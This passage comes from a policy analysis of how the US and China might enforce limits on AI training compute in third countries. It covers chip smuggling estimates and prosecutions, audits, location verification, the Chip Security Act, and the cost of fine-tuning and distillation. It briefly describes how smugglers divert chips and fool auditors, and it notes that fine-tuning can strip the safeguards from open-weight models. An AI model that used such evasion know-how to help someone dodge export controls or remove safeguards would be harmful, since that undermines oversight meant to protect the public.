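A looser limit would be much harder to break with old chips. To complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at half their peak speed, a country would need about 50,000 of the 14 nm chips or 158,000 of the 28 nm ones. The 28 nm cluster would use about 95 MW, as much as a small city, and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it.

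### The countries that already make the parts

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could build an alternative supply of advanced AI chips much faster than any newcomer. Together they already cover fabrication, memory, packaging and lithography, and South Korean start-ups could provide the first accelerator designs.

The four countries would still lack American design software, some American machines for etching and inspecting wafers, and the light sources made in California for ASML's EUV machines. Their factories could keep running on installed equipment and stockpiled parts, perhaps for many months. Replacing the American machines would take years, but the countries would not have to develop everything from scratch, because Tokyo Electron already competes with American firms in etching and coating.

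The United States could make this very expensive for them by withholding parts and software, but that would also cut off its own supply of AI chips. TSMC's factory in Arizona can make some of them, but most would still need packaging in Taiwan. Both sides would lose so much that neither could safely rely on the other giving in. An agreement that these four governments opposed would therefore be nearly unenforceable, even if Washington and Beijing agreed on everything.

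The two governments could give the suppliers a commercial reason to help. Third countries hold only about 18% of the world's AI computing power, so refusing to supply some of them would cost TSMC and SK hynix relatively little. Access to China is worth much more, especially to ASML and the South Korean memory makers. If the agreement reopened some trade with China, the suppliers could gain more there than they lost elsewhere. Washington would then have to accept faster growth in Chinese chipmaking, which its controls are meant to prevent.

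The United States already works with suppliers through Pax Silica, a coalition on chip supply chains that India joined in February 2026. Washington could use it to negotiate a common embargo, but China is not a member, and much of the group's purpose is to reduce members' dependence on China.

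## Smuggling and diversion of AI chips

A country under embargo that couldn't make its own AI chips might still buy smuggled ones. Smugglers have taken large numbers of American chips into China despite US controls. Under a joint scheme, China would try to stop this trade, but smugglers could sell to smaller countries, which would need far fewer chips than China.

### How chips reach forbidden buyers

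In most known cases, the chips were first sold legally and then diverted to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common pattern. A front company orders the chips, the paperwork names an end user who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. By then, two or three sales may separate the manufacturer from the chips.

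Selling these chips inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Dealers there can look for customers fairly openly, which gives researchers something to count.

### How many chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). They multiplied the number of dealers in China (roughly 38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). About 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000 in total.

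The number of dealers has some support, since the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in 2024 and the New York Times nearly 100. Sales per dealer are much less certain. Reporters spoke to about three dozen dealers, whose accounts ranged from dozens of chips a month to a single order of 2,000.

Later estimates also cover 2025:

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
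| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure by a year. Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. The first used an updated version of the CNAS method and came to 700,000. The second started from the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the total up to 530,000 by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light.

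The two results are fairly close, but their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway. Epoch based the detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine tenths of the reported chips, and Epoch's model allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone to China. There is good evidence that smugglers have moved tens of thousands of chips, but it is much harder to say whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million.

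### The prosecutions

Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as CyberScoop recalled after US prosecutors charged six men in three weeks in the spring of 2026. These are the main American cases since late 2025:

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand | Charges made public in November 2025 |
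| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported, or nearly exported | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, and prosecutors charged two other men |
| Supermicro employees and a contractor | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company that sent many on to China | Contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, while the company's co-founder denies the charges |
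| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers sent through Malaysia | One man charged in October 2026 |

The dollar totals can overstate how much reached China. The Hao Global figure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* includes attempted exports, and investigators seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. Epoch reports that, according to the plea deal, 1,776 chips reached China.

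Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say most of the servers were sent on to China, but they specify only $510 million worth, sent in April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly falsified records and showed auditors dummy servers (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

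These cases move slowly. Prosecutors filed the Supermicro charges ten months after the shipments cited in them, and the contractor's sentencing is set for September 2027. The co-founder's trial has been postponed to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prison sentences may deter dealers, but a developer with 1,000 smuggled H100s could break the limit in MIRI's draft long before anyone came to trial.

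Other governments are also investigating. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the total would be more than 7,000.

### Megaspeed

The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It has bought between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Nvidia's inspections had found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there.

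BIS began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department took over the criminal side after BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. But Malaysian trade records cited in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. Nvidia's ban either failed to stop sales through other companies or came too late to stop chips already on their way.

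On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, and it will by default refuse any licence to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Singapore is continuing its own investigation (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

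The Entity List decision came four days after BIS began requiring licences for chip sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. That rule does not mention Megaspeed or give evidence of diversion for each country, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). Had the rule been in force earlier, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences, so BIS could have asked about the company's owners and customers before the first chips arrived. But a licence would not have shown BIS where the chips were a year later.

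### What BIS can check

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in 2025, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed alone spent roughly twenty times the 2026 budget on Nvidia hardware. BIS also regulates machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and thousands of other goods. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter chip security, argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling.

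In 2024, BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Oceania. In 2022 and 2023, it completed roughly 1,100 to 1,500 checks a year on foreign buyers of all types of goods. Nvidia's output for 2026 is equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about nine million of its current chips. If a fifth of those go abroad, each check would have to cover more than 1,000 chips, even if BIS checked nothing else.

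That comparison overstates the difficulty of inspecting large buyers. Most chips go to big data centres, and inspectors can count tens of thousands in one visit. A few hundred inspections a year might therefore cover most of the chips abroad. Such inspections would be much less useful for finding a thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse.

### Registries and audits

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it should be. If police found a smuggled chip, they could use the registry to identify its last lawful owner, and a buyer with a history of missing chips could lose future supplies. No international registry exists, but governments could start one quickly because manufacturers already give chips serial numbers. A registry cannot show that a chip has moved unless someone reports the move or inspects the site.

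Audits provide that check, and they are the most mature remedy because Nvidia and BIS already carry them out. The Supermicro case shows their main weakness, which is that a server can look genuine without containing the registered chips. Inspectors could instead verify each chip's identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which would be much harder to fake than a label.

A company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips or bring diverted ones back for the day. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, rightly argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

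### Checking location by signal delay

Location verification could find missing chips between inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

A signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of the server, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has been moved, because the network may be busy. A chip that never replies could be in China, broken or in storage, so officials would have to treat long silence as a reason to inspect.

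The method works best when the forbidden country is far away, which is a problem for an agreement that covers more countries than just China. Suppose Belgium had joined and France had not. The French border is about 60 km from Brussels, so the reply would have to arrive within about 0.4 milliseconds to prove that a chip in Brussels had not crossed it. Ordinary delays in the network and the chip could easily take that long. The EU's single market would also make it easier to move chips from Belgium to France than from Malaysia to China.

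Signal delay also does not reveal what a chip is computing, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place. Engineers understand the basic technique well, but nobody has tested it on millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location this way.

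### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a safeguard of this kind for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. It is now one of three chip-security bills that negotiators may add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The defence bill's final text is due this month.

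The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. His account is not conclusive, because he cosponsored the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, but it is consistent with the fact that Nvidia has already built similar software.

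The Act's effect would depend on which safeguards the Commerce Department chose. The committee's version would let the department require just one of several, including location signals and periodic audits, and would give it up to a year to impose the requirement. If the department chose audits, the Act might add little to current practice.

The Act is also meant to help find chips illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". For an AI agreement, that phrase would have to include countries that had refused the limits. The requirement would apply to chips exported, resold or transferred abroad after it took effect, so it might not cover chips already installed unless they were moved.

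### If China enforced the rules too

China could act against smuggling in ways the United States can't, by making the resale of smuggled chips illegal, questioning dealers and inspecting the companies that use the chips. If an agreement also let those companies buy more American chips legally, they would have less reason to pay smugglers, who charge 1.5 to 2 times the normal price according to Epoch's figures.

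Most smuggling networks would then lose their main market. Some would close, and dealers would find it harder to hide small orders among large ones. But a government that wanted 1,000 H100s could offer ten times the 2025 price and still pay only about $310 million, so higher prices would discourage companies much more than governments.

The number of chips that still get through matters more than the percentage that enforcement stops. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. The table assumes that one buyer gets all the chips that still get through in a year, puts them in one data centre and runs them at half their peak speed. Its group sizes are 16 H100s, from MIRI's draft, and 758 H100s, from the BIS rule on rentals.

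| Chips leaked in a year | Groups of 16 | Groups of 758 | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 (the 2025 estimate) | 30,000 | 633 | 1.2 hours | 5 days |
| 4,800 (99% less) | 300 | 6 | 5 days | 16 months |
| 480 (99.9% less) | 30 | None | 7 weeks | 13 years |

Even the smallest smuggling case in the table would exceed a 16-chip limit. The 400 older chips in the Janford case, the smallest of the American prosecutions, have the computing power of about 126 H100s and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The draft's limits could still slow down ordinary companies, which would fear prosecution, but they would not stop a government willing to use smugglers.

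A limit of 758 chips would be easier to defend, but more than twice that many Hao Global chips are known to have reached China. The two governments would have to cut the 2025 flow by more than 99.8% to keep one buyer from getting 758 chips in a year. A leak of 480 chips would matter little under the present BIS rule, since a customer can already rent that many without triggering the licence requirement.

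A training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could still work despite a fair amount of smuggling. Exceeding it within a year would take about 6,300 H100s. That is several times the number of Hao Global chips known to have reached China, though far fewer than prosecutors say were in the Supermicro case. The chips would use close to 9 megawatts, and intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing either the purchases or the data centre.

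Smuggled chips also accumulate. A buyer that received 4,800 a year would have 9,600 after two years, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months. The two governments would therefore need to find chips that had already been smuggled as well as stop further smuggling.

The largest stock of smuggled chips is in China. If Epoch's median estimate is right, 1,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 0.2% of the smuggled computing power there. Chinese owners might sell older chips abroad once they could buy newer ones legally. Beijing could offer an amnesty to owners who registered their chips, then punish anyone who exported them. Washington would have to let China keep the chips, because demanding their return would give the owners a reason to hide them.

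## Fine-tuning and other work that needs few chips

Even if the United States and China stopped all chip smuggling, a developer in a third country could download a published model and fine-tune it on a single server. Export licences, cloud checks and limits on chipmaking work by making large amounts of computing hard to get, but fine-tuning needs so little that most universities could do it with chips they already have.

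### What fine-tuning costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. This gives a simple rule:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only these "active" ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 long books, would take 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10⁹, or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s, which fit in one server, would finish in under three hours at 40% of their peak speed. At a rental price of $5 per chip per hour, the job would cost about $105.

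According to Epoch AI, the original training of gpt-oss-120B took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 160,000 times as much. The same eight chips would need 49 years to do it.

Memory is often a bigger obstacle than speed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the chips have to store each parameter along with several other numbers used to adjust it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For gpt-oss-120B, that is 1.9 terabytes, or the memory of about 24 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would leave only 16 H100s unmonitored, though a developer willing to train more slowly could keep some of the numbers in ordinary memory.

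Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, removes most of this obstacle. A model stores its parameters in large tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged while training two thinner ones, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The developer then multiplies the thin tables together to get a correction the same size as the original table, and adds the correction to the original. The two thin tables contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the number in the original.

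The chips no longer need to store the extra numbers for the frozen parameters, so gpt-oss-120B fits comfortably on one eight-chip server. LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic. The thin tables can represent only a limited range of changes, so LoRA is better at redirecting a model's existing abilities than at teaching it a large new body of knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, and no lab can enforce them once the weights are public, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out.

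### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can get more from limited computing by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method usually called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were used to train several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

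About 4 billion tokens of R1's answers are enough for this. By the rule above, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Alibaba had already used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the base model, so the distillation added about 0.02%.

| Job | FLOP | Time on eight H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B on a billion tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | Under 3 hours |
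| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| Training gpt-oss-120B | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 49 years |
| Training GPT-5 (a speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 660 years |

The first two jobs also use far less than 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft would require approval. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a lot of ordinary university research.

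Mathematics scores overstate how well distillation works in general, because mathematics is one of the subjects where it works best. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and some do well on popular tests but less well on other work.

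The developer also needs access to a stronger model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on answers from its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. An agreement could require American and Chinese companies to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. But if the stronger model is open-weight, as R1 is, the developer can run it privately, and nobody else will see it collecting answers.

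### How far behind the open models are

A fine-tuned model's capabilities depend mainly on the model the developer starts from. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on Epoch AI's combined index of many tests. In October 2025 the gap was about three months.

The gap is probably larger in some of the areas that matter most to an agreement. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks such as finding flaws in software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

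*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even with the longer gap, people could download a model close to the best closed one within a year of its release.

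Running such a model doesn't require a data centre either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year or less before. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

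### A fixed limit covers less each year

Developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. As a result, a limit set in FLOP allows more capable models every year.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will fall 81-fold in four years. A model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would then take about 1.2 × 10²², so the two governments would have to lower a 10²⁴ limit to about 10²² to keep prohibiting it. Sixteen H100s could complete such a run in about nine days using 8-bit numbers, and a group of chips that small could escape monitoring under MIRI's draft.

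The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. Some later estimates are lower and others are higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), estimates about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on how it averages the results.

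| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ limit must become after four years | Time until it must reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 × 10²² | 6 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10²⁰ | 2 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, lower figure) | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 20 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, higher figure) | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 14 months |

The rate in the last row can't hold for four years, because it implies that one H100 could train a model equal to DeepSeek-R1 in less than 15 minutes. But even the tenfold rate would make a strict limit unenforceable within about two years.

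### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved little compute. The big exception was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute efficiency improved more than 3,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 for a developer at the frontier, but less than 100-fold for one with very little compute.

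If this is right, it is good news for an agreement, because a country with few chips would benefit less from new methods, and its researchers would find it harder to discover methods that help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate very far to draw conclusions about modern training runs. They also left out inventions since 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

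MIRI's analysis tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each of several test scores from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold at another. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two models that had used compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the post's author removed both, the post's higher estimate fell to 44-fold and its lower estimate stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the spread made the method unreliable, and added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. The critic's own forecast for one test score still implied roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year.

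Ho and Gundlach disagree with MIRI partly because they measure different things. Ho and Gundlach mostly measure improvements in the basic stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. MIRI measures how little compute other developers need to match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated, including by distillation and all later training. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. It used about one eleventh as much compute, if the estimate for GPT-5 is roughly right.

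The speed of catching up matters more for a limit on other countries, because the two governments would be trying to keep known abilities from spreading. That speed would probably fall once an agreement took effect, because there would be fewer new closed models to learn from and developers outside the agreement would have less compute for experiments. But Barnett warns that models able to do AI research could find better methods without any large training run. Three- to tenfold a year seems a reasonable range to plan for, and at that rate the governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ within two to four years.

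Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft, to restrain AI for more than a few months. But researchers outside the agreement could still publish a better training method that anyone could use.

### Work that still needs many chips

Reinforcement learning takes much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. Suppose a developer gives gpt-oss-120B 500,000 problems and has it attempt each one 16 times, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. That is 80 billion tokens. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six, so the total is 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as in the fine-tuning example. Chips also run less efficiently when generating text. At 20%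 of their peak speed, eight H100s would need more than three weeks.

DeepSeek has said that the reinforcement learning and related work for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China that calculates just as fast. That work would take more than a year on 16 H800s, but about eight days on 758, the number a Chinese customer can rent without a licence under the current American rule.

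The leading companies now use far more than that. xAI indicated in 2025 that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used about as much compute as the earlier stage of training. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training the whole model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of that went to reinforcement learning, a country with 1,000 H100s would need about 20 years to match that half. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can replace this kind of training, because a model needs to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings.

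Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. A developer without enough chips to serve many users would get little of this feedback.

Most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to experiments rather than finished training runs, according to Epoch AI. This was true even of MiniMax and Zhipu, whose combined compute budget in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. No third country under an embargo could support a company on that scale.

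Serving a model to the public takes a moderate number of chips by comparison. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported using an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day to serve its two main models, which generated 168 billion tokens of answers. Each eight-chip server produced about 14,800 tokens a second.

Those figures also give a rough idea of how many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) a small country could run. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, about 270 chips could run 10,000 agents on a model like R1. Agents also have to read code and documents, which might at least double the number of chips needed, and today's best models probably need more chips than R1. A government with 1,000 chips could therefore run a large team of agents, but it could not supply a whole economy or compete with companies that have hundreds of thousands of chips.

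The same chips will also do more each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about a threefold drop. A country that couldn't buy new chips would miss the savings from better hardware, but it could still get the threefold gain from better algorithms by using open models.

Denying a country chips is therefore a good way to limit how widely it can use AI in its economy or armed forces, but it doesn't work well for preventing a single harmful act. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

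### Limits on training, release and use

Control of AI chips and cloud computing can extend a limit on large training runs to other countries if the two governments set the limit high enough to enforce and lower it as methods improve, but it can't extend a limit on fine-tuning. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* would prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, but a developer could repeat the billion-token job described above more than 3,000 times before reaching that total. The prohibition would mostly affect large-scale reinforcement learning, the kind of further training most likely to add major new abilities.

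Limits on use fall between the two. A cloud provider can refuse to host a service with millions of users or a team of 100,000 agents, because the customer has to rent a large cluster, but it can't stop someone from running a downloaded model on one server at home. Even the combined limits on training, use and cloud access that Chatham House proposes would miss a small user with a good open-weight model, because the model is already trained and the user needs neither a cloud account nor the developer's permission.

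A limit on release must apply before publication, because cutting off a company's chips afterwards does not recall the model. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett notes that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, even if the developer never published it.

Washington and Beijing could do much of this at home. The leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison come from American and Chinese companies, such as OpenAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. If both governments required testing before release and could forbid publication, developers in third countries would lose their main source of stronger models to fine-tune. Chip controls abroad would then only need to stop companies such as France's Mistral from training replacements above the limit, a more manageable task.

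Such a rule would hurt other countries. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists advantages that AISI sees in open models, including privacy, lower prices and independence from a provider that could change or withdraw the service. Governments that already resent American chip controls would lose the kind of AI model that nobody can switch off. The United States and China could reduce the harm by forbidding publication only of models that failed specific tests, for example on biological weapons.

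The two governments would also have to act quickly. If open models remain four to ten months behind closed ones, the governments would have about that long between seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model and finding it in one that anyone can download. Negotiating a full agreement would probably take longer, so they might first agree to hold back only the releases that worried them most while they settled the rest.
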